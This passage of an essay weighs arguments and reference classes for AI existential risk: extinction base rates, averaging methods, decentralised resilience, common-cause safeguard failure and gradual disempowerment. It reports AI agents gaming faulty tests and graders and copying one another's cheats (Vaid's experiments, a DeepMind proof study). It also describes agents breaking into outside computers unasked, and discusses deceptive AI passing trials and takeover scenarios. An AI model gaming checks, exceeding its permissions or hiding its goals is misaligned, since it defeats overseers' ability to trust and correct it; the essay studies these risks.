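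Human expansion took tens of thousands of years, so he also had to convert it into a risk over fifty years. He gave equal weight to two assumptions. The first is that AI would move at the pace of a biological species, which multiplies the human figures by zero. The second is that extinctions depend on how much computation the newcomer has performed, and that within fifty years AI would perform as much as humans have in all of history, which leaves the figures unchanged. Most of the zeros in this class therefore come from the first assumption, about speed, and not from newcomers that proved harmless.

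### Large animals after people arrived

Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammal weighing a tonne or more survived the extinctions of roughly the past 50,000 years. Australia lost every land species of 50 kg or more, while Africa and southern Asia lost far fewer. Hardly any mammal species under 10 kg died out on the continents.

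Svenning and colleagues attribute the extinctions to human hunting. Earlier ice ages had equally severe climate swings but did not selectively wipe out the largest animals. The losses also came at different times in different places, and where no earlier human relatives had lived, they came around or after the arrival of modern humans. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a more recent review, still treats the relative roles of climate and people as debated, and cites evidence that environmental change made some species more vulnerable. If climate caused some of the extinctions, the 50% figure overstates the new species' effect.

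Freitas-Groff compares a sudden jump in AI capabilities to the sudden arrival of humans on a continent. By his figures, people wiped out 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they appeared suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer. This suggests that gradual exposure helps. A less comforting explanation, which Svenning and colleagues also mention, is that earlier human relatives may already have exterminated the most vulnerable animals there, leaving only the hardier ones. "Suddenly" is also relative, since the South American sites where people killed megafauna span about 10,000 years.

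A 50% loss of species implies a 50% risk to humanity only if humans are exchangeable with the animals in the count. Like those animals, people weigh more than 45 kg and breed slowly, which made the animals easy to hunt to extinction. But there are eight billion people, living in every climate, and they can discuss what is killing them. Someone who thinks these differences matter should use a lower figure, though the fossil record doesn't show how much lower.

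### Birds on islands, and other humans

As another comparison, the survey uses mammals that people have introduced to islands. Rats, for example, aren't highly intelligent, but they have abilities that the local birds had never faced. In *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands*, Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues studied 220 islands and found that a bird species was more likely to have vanished where more kinds of predatory mammal had become established. From their data, Freitas-Groff takes each introduced predator to raise a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and each introduced herbivore not to raise it.

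That sounds small next to New Zealand's loss of 40–50% of its native bird species since people arrived. *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals* attributes more than half of those losses to introduced predators. One reason for the difference is that the 0.6 points are for a single kind of predator, and people brought several. AI companies will presumably release many systems, so the combined effect of several predators may be the better guide.

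Humans are also 12 times as likely to drive an island species extinct as a continental one, according to *Scientists’ warning*. Ecologists hesitate to extrapolate from such losses even to other animals, which is a much smaller step than extrapolating to people and machines. Wiens, an author of a 2025 study of extinctions, says in Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025) that "past extinctions do not reflect current and future threats."

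Neanderthals look like a closer match for humanity than mammoths or flightless birds, since they resembled the arriving modern humans and lived in similar ways. But nobody knows why they disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 respondents, mostly researchers in the field, to rate possible causes from 0 to 6. Demographic causes, such as small populations and inbreeding, averaged 3.41, environmental causes 3.08, and competition with modern humans 2.40.

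Some serious researchers disagree. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) found that Neanderthals and modern humans exploited similar niches, and they argue that competition caused the extinction. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* explores a third explanation, in which small groups of modern humans kept arriving and gradually absorbed the Neanderthals by interbreeding.

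Freitas-Groff left other human species out of the calculation because the base rate was so unclear. His rough guess was that modern humans may have wiped out one of about 18 species in the genus, or 6%, which is close to the arithmetic mean for species in general. This agreement means little, because if the Neanderthals died out due to their small numbers, their extinction is poor evidence about the risk to eight billion people.

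### Which causes of extinction AI could share

Most predators never wipe out their prey. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains that prey evolve better defences as predators improve, and that predators starve when prey become scarce, which lets the prey recover. A predator usually causes an extinction only if it has other food and reaches animals with no evolved defences. Humans met both conditions, since they spread quickly into new regions, ate almost anything, and hunted with tools and in groups.

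AI would partly meet the first condition. Nobody has evolved defences against it, but people can invent defences much faster than they evolve them. As for the second condition, AI systems now depend on people to run power stations and make chips, so an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working. This protection weakens as machines take over that work.

How newcomers kill also matters. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* links invasive species to the loss of 82 bird species and 70 subspecies since 1500. Predation affected 117 of these, habitat damage 31, disease 29 and competition only six, with some affected in more than one way.

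| Cause | Role in past extinctions | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and predation | Probably the main cause for large animals; the commonest harm from invaders to island birds | AI kills people because they could interfere with its plans |
| Habitat loss | The leading threat to species today | AI takes the land, energy or water that people need |
| Disease | Helped to kill some island birds | An AI, or someone using one, releases an engineered pathogen |
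| Competition | Rarely enough by itself | AI does the work and owns the wealth that people live on |
| Climate | Disputed | No direct one, though a separate crisis could weaken people's defences |

Some people expect humanity to lose out to AI peacefully, as machines outcompete people for jobs and resources. In nature, competition alone has seldom driven a species extinct, which supports the sceptics. *Species invasions and extinction* (Sax and Gaines, 2008) reports that on islands, exotic predators have killed off many native animals, but competition from exotic plants has killed off few native plants. Habitat loss is a better comparison for those who worry about AI. A farmer who clears a forest has nothing against the animals in it, and the feared AI may likewise be indifferent to people but want the space they occupy.

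None of this shows that intelligence made humans so destructive. Steinhardt looked for evidence on whether more intelligent species more often drive others extinct and found none. The closest evidence was a study reporting that more intelligent mammals were less likely to go extinct themselves. This is mildly reassuring for humans, if it also holds when the threat is more intelligent than they are.

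### Losing resources without dying out

Many of the large animal species that met humans survived, but in much smaller numbers. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the population histories of 139 surviving species from their DNA and finds declines in 91% of them. It estimates that the total abundance and mass of megafauna fell by 92–95% over 50,000 years. A species can therefore lose nearly all of its population and still exist, but such a loss would count as an existential catastrophe for humanity if it were permanent.

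Freitas-Groff tried to measure this by the share of resources that newcomers take. That share depends heavily on the resource. Humans use about half of the world's land, but people and their livestock make up 4% of animal biomass and 0.016% of all biomass. After the same adjustments for apes and for speed, the arithmetic mean for species is 6% and the geometric mean is 0.014%.

The comparison with organisations gives higher estimates, with means of 20% and 29%. It rests on the idea that governments and companies combine many minds and so are more capable than any one person. Government spending in the United States equals 44% of national output, for example, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. But organisations consist of people, who often hand over resources willingly, so the share of the economy that organisations hold is a poor measure of what individuals have lost.

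Freitas-Groff adds forecasts of automation and the rate at which major inventions transformed society, and estimates that AI will eventually have 5% to 60% of the resources now open to people, with means of about 16% and 26%. He was surprised that these figures were so far above those for extinction. The gap is suggestive, but it is partly due to mixing different quantities. Half the world's land is a share, while the frequency with which inventions transform society is a probability, and neither measures whether people would still be in control.

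### Known threats, recalls and AI incidents

The class of known extinction threats includes asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attacks. The highest estimate, 0.056% over fifty years, is for bioterrorism. Freitas-Groff thinks these figures are probably too low for AI, because killing everyone is hard to do by accident and easier for something that is trying to do it. But the class contains only threats that researchers could estimate from evidence, so a more speculative danger might deserve a lower figure.

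Extinction is also a very extreme outcome. Steinhardt instead counted historical events that killed at least 10% of the world's people within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. He estimated from this record that one happens about every five centuries, which gives a chance of about 5% over 25 years. He added another ten percentage points for AI on his own judgement, because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate, as past causes of catastrophe could.

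The failure rate of products depends heavily on how failure is defined. Manufacturers eventually recall 58.5% of American car models, and regulators or companies withdraw 1.35% of new drugs for safety reasons, but the estimated chance of dying from recalled meat is about one in five billion. Recalls become more common as a society grows more careful, so a high recall rate can be a sign of safety. Freitas-Groff considers product defects nearly the least informative reference class.

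He ranks AI incidents lowest. At the time, probably fewer than ten incidents in the database had killed anyone. He extrapolated to eight billion deaths by fitting several standard curves to the death tolls, but none passed a test of fit. Most gave a yearly chance of extinction of effectively zero, but the Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, gave one as high as 0.01%.

The trouble is easy to reproduce. Under a Pareto distribution that starts at one death, the chance that a fatal incident kills at least x people is

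1 / xᵃ,

where a smaller value of *a* means a longer tail. If *a* is 1, one incident in 100 kills at least 100 people, and one in eight billion kills everyone. If *a* is 0.5, these become one in ten and one in about 89,000. Now suppose there have been ten fatal incidents, each with fewer than 100 deaths. The probability of that record is 90% in the first case and 35% in the second, a Bayes factor of only 2.6. Yet the two cases disagree about extinction by a factor of 89,000. Many more small incidents would pin down the curve for small incidents, but people would still have to assume that it continues unchanged for another eight or nine orders of magnitude.

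There is also no reason to think that an AI takeover would be a very large version of a fatal car crash. The most relevant incidents of 2025 and 2026 were of a different kind, such as the tests in which AI agents broke into outside companies' computers without being asked. A break-in that kills nobody is recorded as zero deaths, so under the method above it would count as evidence of safety. Like other close calls, it is better evidence of how often AI systems exceed what their makers allow than of how many people a more capable system would kill.

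### Two ways to average

To combine the classes, Freitas-Groff began with equal weights, reduced them for entries that nearly duplicated each other, and raised them for comparisons that he found persuasive. New species got the most weight and known threats the next most. He then calculated both kinds of mean. Rounded figures for known threats, inventions and species, with equal weights, show the difference:

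- **Arithmetic mean:** (0.005% + 4% + 6.7%) / 3 ≈ 3.6%.
- **Geometric mean of the odds:** the odds are about 0.00005, 0.0417 and 0.0718. The cube root of their product is 0.0053, which is a probability of about 0.5%.

If the lowest estimate were a thousand times lower, the arithmetic mean would still be 3.6%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. If the highest were 67% instead of 6.7%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 24%, but the geometric mean only to 1.6%.

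A single zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the smallest figure above zero in the same list. This can have the odd effect of pushing the geometric mean above the arithmetic mean of the original list. For example, in the list 0%, 4% and 6.7%, the zero becomes 4% and the geometric mean comes to 4.8%. Something similar happened with AI incidents, where the geometric mean in the table is about twice the arithmetic mean because he replaced the zeros only when calculating the geometric mean.

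People who pool forecasts disagree about which mean to use. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put the same event at 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds is 3.2%. On past questions with known answers, the geometric mean has tended to be more accurate. It also gives the same result whether the estimates are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. For example, if the three estimates given earlier are updated by a Bayes factor of 11, the geometric mean gives 5.5% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 25% if the updating comes first and 29% if the pooling does.

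But those accuracy tests used forecasts from people who had each weighed up what they knew. A reference class such as asteroid impacts is more like a hypothesis about which cases AI resembles than a person's considered opinion about AI. If exactly one class is the right guide, and each class is weighted by the probability that it is the right one, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. The order of updating then stops mattering too, because the evidence also shifts the weights towards the classes that made it more probable. For this survey, that makes the higher averages easier to defend than the lower ones.

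### Whether the result is a prior

Freitas-Groff gets a probability of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on the choices made in the calculation, with means of about 0.03% and 4%. He calls the work rough and non-academic, admits to playing "a bit fast and loose" with the model, and invites others to change the weights. The document also gives the arithmetic mean for species as 6.69% in one place and 8.24% in another. He intends the figures as a starting point for people to adjust based on other arguments, and his own estimates are higher.

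A person who disagrees with the weights seems to have little reason to adopt one of these averages as a prior. Suppose two people accept every figure in the survey and consider only new species and known threats. If one gives new species a weight of 90% and the other gives it 10%, they get 6% and 0.7% respectively. They disagree about whether AI is more like a new species or a known threat such as an asteroid, which is roughly the disagreement that optimists and pessimists started with. Averaging their answers would add no information about AI.

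The survey is more useful before its estimates are averaged, because it shows what someone has to believe to reach each one. Of the estimates based on past deaths, only the one from the megafauna puts the probability of extinction well above 50%. Relying on it means treating humans as the only relevant precedent and assuming that AI would act far faster than they did. Car recalls also give a figure above 50%, but they involve faulty products rather than extinctions. An estimate below 0.01% requires almost as much confidence that a machine able to make plans is no more dangerous than threats that can't.

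## The argument that decentralised societies are hard to destroy

Comparisons with inventions, species and products are mostly about how dangerous AI might be. A separate argument for optimism is about what AI would have to overcome. Eight billion people live under about 200 governments and work for millions of firms, and they have no headquarters whose loss would bring everything down. Optimists argue that such a society can absorb almost any shock, even one from machines cleverer than its members. The reasoning has four steps:

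1. Many people hold a share of knowledge and power. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is local, such as which machine is standing idle, and that no central planner could gather it all. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that farmers and fishers often managed shared water and fish stocks well by making their own rules. Anyone who seized one centre of power in such a society would control only a small part of it.
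2. Rivals check one another. Customers leave a firm that cheats them, and states form alliances against an aggressive neighbour.
3. Failures stay local. When one bank or government collapses, others carry on and can help to clear up.
4. People adapt as harm appears. Different communities try different remedies, and others copy those that work.

Hayek and Ostrom explained why decentralised arrangements work well, but working well does not by itself make these arrangements hard to destroy. For example, no planner runs a large city's food supply, but most of the shops, warehouses and payment systems involved rely on the same electricity grid.

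### Hanson's prior

Robin Hanson, who argued with Yudkowsky about reference classes, is the best-known defender of this view. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview with the writer Richard Hanania, he starts by arguing that the world has grown and changed through the sum of many innovations, almost all of which made a modest difference to one region or industry. He argues that any single organisation is a small part of the whole, and that what happens inside it seldom matters much to everyone else.

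The scenario Yudkowsky fears would break this pattern in several ways. One venture, too small for most people to have noticed, would have to outgrow the rest of the world before anyone could react. Its goals would have to change radically as it grew, and it would then have to impose the new goals on everybody. Hanson puts the chance of a fast takeoff of this kind ending the world at less than 1%.

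In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson gave some of his evidence on how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. The most-cited academic papers collect only a small share of all citations, and this pattern looks the same in every field. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but he thinks computing had produced similar jumps for 70 years. He says he would reconsider if someone showed him single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

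Hanson also points out that large companies are already agents far more capable than any individual. They have goals and spend money on improving themselves, yet none has taken over the world. He attributes this to investors always looking for whatever they can improve most cheaply, which uses up the easy gains and evens out returns. If smarter firms reliably grew faster, a fund could beat the market by buying shares in the smartest ones, but Hanson says this doesn't work. An AI venture could improve far faster than its rivals only if it had found a much easier way of doing something important that all the others had missed.

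Competition and law also hold firms in check. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects advanced AI systems to control one another through law, property rights and chains of command, because these methods are robust and already in place. People could then share the protection, since a law that stops one program from stealing from another might also stop it from stealing from a person.

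When control of an AI system fails, Hanson expects the harm to fall mainly on those who relied on it. Investors who let an AI run their company might lose their money, which gives them a reason to watch it. He compares the remaining losses to the waste in any large organisation, where some staff do very little but the owners still get most of what they want, though they pay more for it.

The comparison with firms shows that being more capable than an individual is not enough to take over the world. But the comparison is weaker evidence about AI, because every firm consists of people. A company that planned to kill everyone would need help from its employees, who would be among the victims. A company also can't copy its best engineer a million times, as it could copy software.

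In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, partly because past progress had been slow and steady. Given what AI agents can already do, that timeline looks far too long. His claim that no single venture will leave the others behind has held up better so far. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan judged that models anyone can download were only months behind the most capable ones.

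Hanson's estimate of less than 1% also doesn't cover every kind of existential catastrophe. According to Hanania, Hanson expects artificial life with values unlike ours to conquer the Earth eventually, but he doesn't expect it to happen suddenly.

### Resilience, and who has to provide it

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define resilience as the capacity of a system to deal with harm while keeping its main functions, and sort the ways of increasing it into four groups:

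- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press;
- building up expertise in government and requiring AI developers to disclose more;
- setting up defences that would be useful whatever AI becomes, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI more widely, through competition, freely available models and several regulators instead of one.

Proponents of spreading AI argue that restricting it creates single points of failure. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same one, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. In the 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Restrictions can also suddenly stop working, for example if somebody leaks a model.

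Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to try out AI on unimportant tasks first, and to shut down or redesign any system that ignores common sense. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on, with other defences in place if it succeeds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, particularly with the idea that controlling AI systems would be enough if their goals were wrong. An AI that could tell which tasks were trials might behave well in all of them and still have the wrong goals.

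Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of adaptation is computer security. When worms first appeared, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and repairing it faster, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful, and that governments' efforts to build resilience against AI have been underwhelming. Their argument is partly about what society could withstand if it prepared, so anyone who uses it to lower an estimate of the risk also has to estimate how likely society is to prepare.

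Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that spreading AI widely might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of releasing a disastrous system. With 100 independent developers, the yearly risk of at least one such release rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If each disaster stayed local, 100 small ones might still be better than one large one. Decentralisation protects people from dangers that have to defeat many defences, but if one careless developer could cause a worldwide disaster, having more developers would make everyone less safe.

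### What outlasted past disasters

Societies have lost a large share of their people or buildings and rebuilt. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of all Europeans in about five years. The population took more than a century to recover, but most towns, courts and universities kept going. After the Second World War, West Germany's output passed its pre-war level by the early 1950s, and by the end of that decade Hiroshima had more people than before the war. These recoveries relied on help from places that had escaped the worst, such as American aid to Europe. If a disaster struck everywhere at once, no one would be able to send such help.

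Political institutions are more fragile. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues studied how long premodern states lasted. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how the risk of death changes with age. The study covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk that a state would end rose steeply for its first two centuries and then levelled off, and this pattern was similar in different parts of the world. Scheffer said in a University of Exeter announcement that modern societies should not expect to be immune, though some past societies had survived crises by reinventing themselves.

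A state can end without its people dying. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of Old World states in which 30% collapsed from within and growing neighbours annexed the rest. Historically, many people whose state disappeared went on farming under new rulers. The record is therefore evidence that institutions often collapse and that extinction is much harder to bring about.

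It is less reassuring about a lasting loss of control. Annexation resembles that outcome, because people survive under rulers they did not choose and can't easily remove. In the model, rivalry between states also ended most of them, although the optimists expect rivalry to protect them. Premodern conquerors grew old and depended on their subjects, and their empires fell in turn. AI rulers might not have those weaknesses.

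The Spanish conquest of the Americas gives some support to both sides. Spain defeated the centralised Aztec and Inca empires within a few decades, but it never fully subdued the Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no single ruler to capture. Decentralisation seems to have delayed their defeat by about three centuries. The Chilean army conquered them in the 1880s, when its advantages in numbers and weapons had become overwhelming.

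### Why the safeguards have to fail separately

Suppose five safeguards stand between an AI system and a catastrophe, and each fails 10% of the time. They might be the developer's tests, a monitoring program, a regulator, a rival company's AI and the courts. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail together is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all five. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The shared cause occurs 1% of the time. For each safeguard still to fail 10% of the time overall, it must fail about 9.1% of the time when the shared cause is absent. The chance that all five fail is then

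0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091⁵ ≈ 0.01,

or about one in 100, which is a thousand times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding five more safeguards with the same weakness would hardly help. Reducing the shared cause from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would cut the risk to about one in 1,000.

If the failures were independent, the fifth safeguard would still have a 90% chance of holding after the other four had failed. With the shared cause, its chance would be less than 1%, because four failures would almost certainly mean that the shared cause had occurred.

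A good record can't easily rule out a shared cause of failure. If such a cause strikes in 1% of emergencies, there is still a 37% chance of getting through 100 emergencies without a total failure, so a clean record of that length favours independence by a Bayes factor of only 2.7.

A safeguard can itself cause many organisations to fail at once if they all rely on it. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. These organisations were largely independent, but they used the same product.

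Parts of a society can also fail together without being in contact. In the model of Old World states, small separate states that start at the same time all collapse after about 500 years, because each goes through the same process. AI systems from different companies could share a weakness if the companies used similar data and training methods.

### Cheating that spread among AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments from November 2026 that tested whether bad behaviour in one AI system makes it more likely in others. The experiments used 20,111 AI agents, and Vaid registered the plans in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its answer was wrong, so any correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code that merely produced the answers the tests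 expected, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the tests.

Some agents worked alone, while others could read a file of their teammates' submissions, usually labelled to show whether the system had accepted each one. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat to see how the other agents would respond to it.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
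|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked it and almost always rejected it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour that cheated | 44% |
| In the same networks, no neighbour that cheated | 2% |

Comparing the same agents under the same rule, alone and after seeing an accepted cheat, shows how misleading it can be to assume independence. If five agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all five would cheat about once in 600,000 trials. If all five had seen an accepted cheat and each then had a 94% chance of copying it, all five would cheat in 73% of trials.

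Even when no cheat had been planted and the team's shared file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Agents who worked alone and read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team members who had an empty file and did not read it.

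Other results are more encouraging about checks. In the large networks, where one planted agent cheated in every round, cheating reached 30% after three rounds if the honest agents said nothing, but only 12% if they posted warnings. The AI reviewer let through only one cheat in 172, even though it was built on the same model as the agents it was checking. Its rejections did not stop the copying because the other agents could still see the rejected cheats. Warnings worked poorly once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned.

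One of the six commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that mixing models from different companies could limit the spread of cheating, but the experiments did not test mixed teams, and the first 14 used a single OpenAI model. Vaid also mentions a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival, so the evidence does not show that one company's models are always more honest.

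These experiments are good evidence that AI agents can fail together, because Vaid controlled what most of them saw. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems would join in an attack on people. Cheating to pass a broken test is a small offence, and it may be tempting mainly because the agents can't pass honestly. The habit also stopped when the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 of them followed the rule.

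Similar behaviour has appeared outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. The foundation cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged bad behaviour without causing it.

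### Whether institutions would still need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions can't function without people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income, so firms have to please consumers and pay workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on police who can refuse an order.

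If AI did nearly all of this work, institutions could run without people and might gradually stop serving them. This could happen without any AI system planning a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to give them less say. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its offices and serve in its army, and a government with capable enough AI would not need its citizens for either.

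An obvious reply is that governments would restrain companies, and voters would restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why these checks could fail together:

- Influence can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes.
- Fixing one institution can put more strain on another. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes.
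- The same incentives affect every institution. A company or an army that hands decisions to AI may beat one that waits for people to decide.

The last of these reasons is the most serious challenge to Hanson, because he relies on competition to keep powerful organisations under control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition is the shared cause of failure, because it pushes every organisation to give people less to do.

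In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that in such accounts feedback loops only ever make things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people who are losing their jobs and influence organise, vote and riot. This is a fair point about any story in which nobody resists, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that governments with advanced AI could predict protests and stop them early.

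Much therefore depends on when people react, because a general strike is a powerful threat only while the economy needs workers. Jedlička expects people to react before advanced AI arrives, in anticipation of it, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail. That would make people less likely to lose power gradually and without resistance, but it might not make the world safer, since Jedlička also expects the reaction to bring major conflict.

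### Harm that builds up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that smaller harms from AI could pile up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most stories about AI catastrophe instead have a decisive moment, such as an AI seizing power. She illustrates this gradual weakening with a story set in 2040, in which several problems make one another harder to solve. Fake material has ruined public debate, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

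Accumulated minor damage could matter even if the five safeguards fail independently. If years of such damage raised each one's failure rate from 10% to 30%, the chance that all five would fail together would rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 400 (0.3⁵). Someone who asked only whether any single harm could destroy society would miss this risk.

Kasirzadeh's story shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but she does not estimate how likely it is. Her hardest claim to defend is that it would be permanent, since societies have usually rebuilt after past collapses. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such harms could be extremely serious but doubt that they would be existential. Combining Kasirzadeh's story with Kulveit and colleagues' story would make a stronger case for permanence, because a society that collapsed after handing most of its work to machines might no longer have the skills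 or the power to rebuild on its own terms.

### How much time people would have to adapt

The history of growth gives reason to doubt that people will always have enough time to adapt. By Hanson's own figures, the economy now doubles nearly 60 times as fast as it did in the farming era. Each small innovation may have mattered little, but together they made growth much faster. Industrialisation also began in particular places, starting with Britain, which by 1913 ruled nearly a quarter of the world's people.

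Hanson can reply that Britain's rise took more than a century, and that other countries copied its machines and caught up. No single firm took over, and Britain's rivals limited its power. This is a good answer to the fear that one company will suddenly rule the world, but Britain's gradual rise and its rivals did not stop it from colonising other peoples.

The next transition could also be much faster. In his essay on AI control, Hanson estimates that an economy run by AI might double every month, and accepts that wars and revolutions could speed up with it. If each doubling of the economy carried a 1% chance of a disastrous war, the risk would be about 0.07% a year at the present rate of about one doubling every 15 years, but about 11% a year with a doubling every month. Courts and parliaments that still worked at human speed would face many years' worth of crises in a single year. Hanson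 concedes that people who don't speed up would be in more danger unless they had faster allies to protect them, and suggests that some AI systems could be those allies.

### Whether AI systems would check one another

The defenders' main answer to all these worries is that there would be many AI systems. Hanson told Hanania that the frightening stories assume a single all-powerful machine with no others to restrain it. If there were a million, each would have to do its work without provoking the rest. Companies and governments would also have good reasons to use their own AI systems to monitor their competitors' systems.

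But rivals can restrain one another without protecting anyone else. European powers fought each other for centuries, yet in the 1880s they agreed on rules for dividing up Africa. Africans could sometimes play one power off against another, but that gave them little lasting protection. AI systems could likewise compete fiercely and still reach agreements that excluded people. A defender of the argument can answer that people build and own AI systems, whereas Africans did not create the European states, train their officials or own their weapons. That is an advantage as long as the owners can tell what their systems are doing and can switch them off.

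A Google DeepMind study, reported by the technology site tbreak, offers a little evidence about whether AI systems will police one another. A group of AI agents working on mathematical proofs had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader and shared it. The group then used fake proofs to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, and some of them audited the fakes, warned the others or filed complaints. They could not stop the cheating because nobody had given them the power to reject a proof.

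So some AI systems will report others, even members of their own team, and systems that worked for competing owners might have more reason to. Whether this would protect people depends on whether the honest systems can act on what they find and would still object if the cheating benefited every AI system at people's expense. The experiments so far have not tested that.

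## How prior beliefs decide the answer when evidence is scarce

Two people can accept the same experiments on AI agents and the same history of inventions and still estimate the risk very differently, because they started with different priors. In a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together sceptics and people worried about AI, the typical sceptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, while the typical worried participant put it at 20%.

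Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor, shows how much evidence it would take to get from one estimate to the other:

- A probability of 0.12% is odds of 0.0012/0.9988, or about 1 to 832.
- A probability of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4.
- The Bayes factor needed is therefore 832/4 = 208.

The sceptic would have to see evidence that is 208 times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. A medical test of about that strength would detect 99% of cases and give a false alarm for one healthy person in 200. Little of the evidence about AI is nearly that strong.

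Weaker evidence can make the two people look further apart than before, even if they agree completely about what it means.

| Bayes factor of the shared evidence | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

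Evidence with a factor of 10 multiplies both the sceptic's odds and the worried person's odds by ten, so the two still differ by a factor of 208. An onlooker might accuse the sceptic of ignoring the evidence, because the new estimate of 1.2% still sounds dismissive. Odds are better than percentages for checking whether a person has responded fairly to evidence, because percentages exaggerate changes near 50% and hide changes near zero.

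### When evidence brings people together

The two councillors who disagreed about the library initially put the probability of a late opening at 60% and 90%. If the builders then finish ten stages on schedule, and a late project is half as likely as a punctual one to finish each stage on schedule, the councillors' estimates fall to 0.15% and 0.87%. Both would now make the same plans for the opening, and statisticians would say that the prior has washed out.

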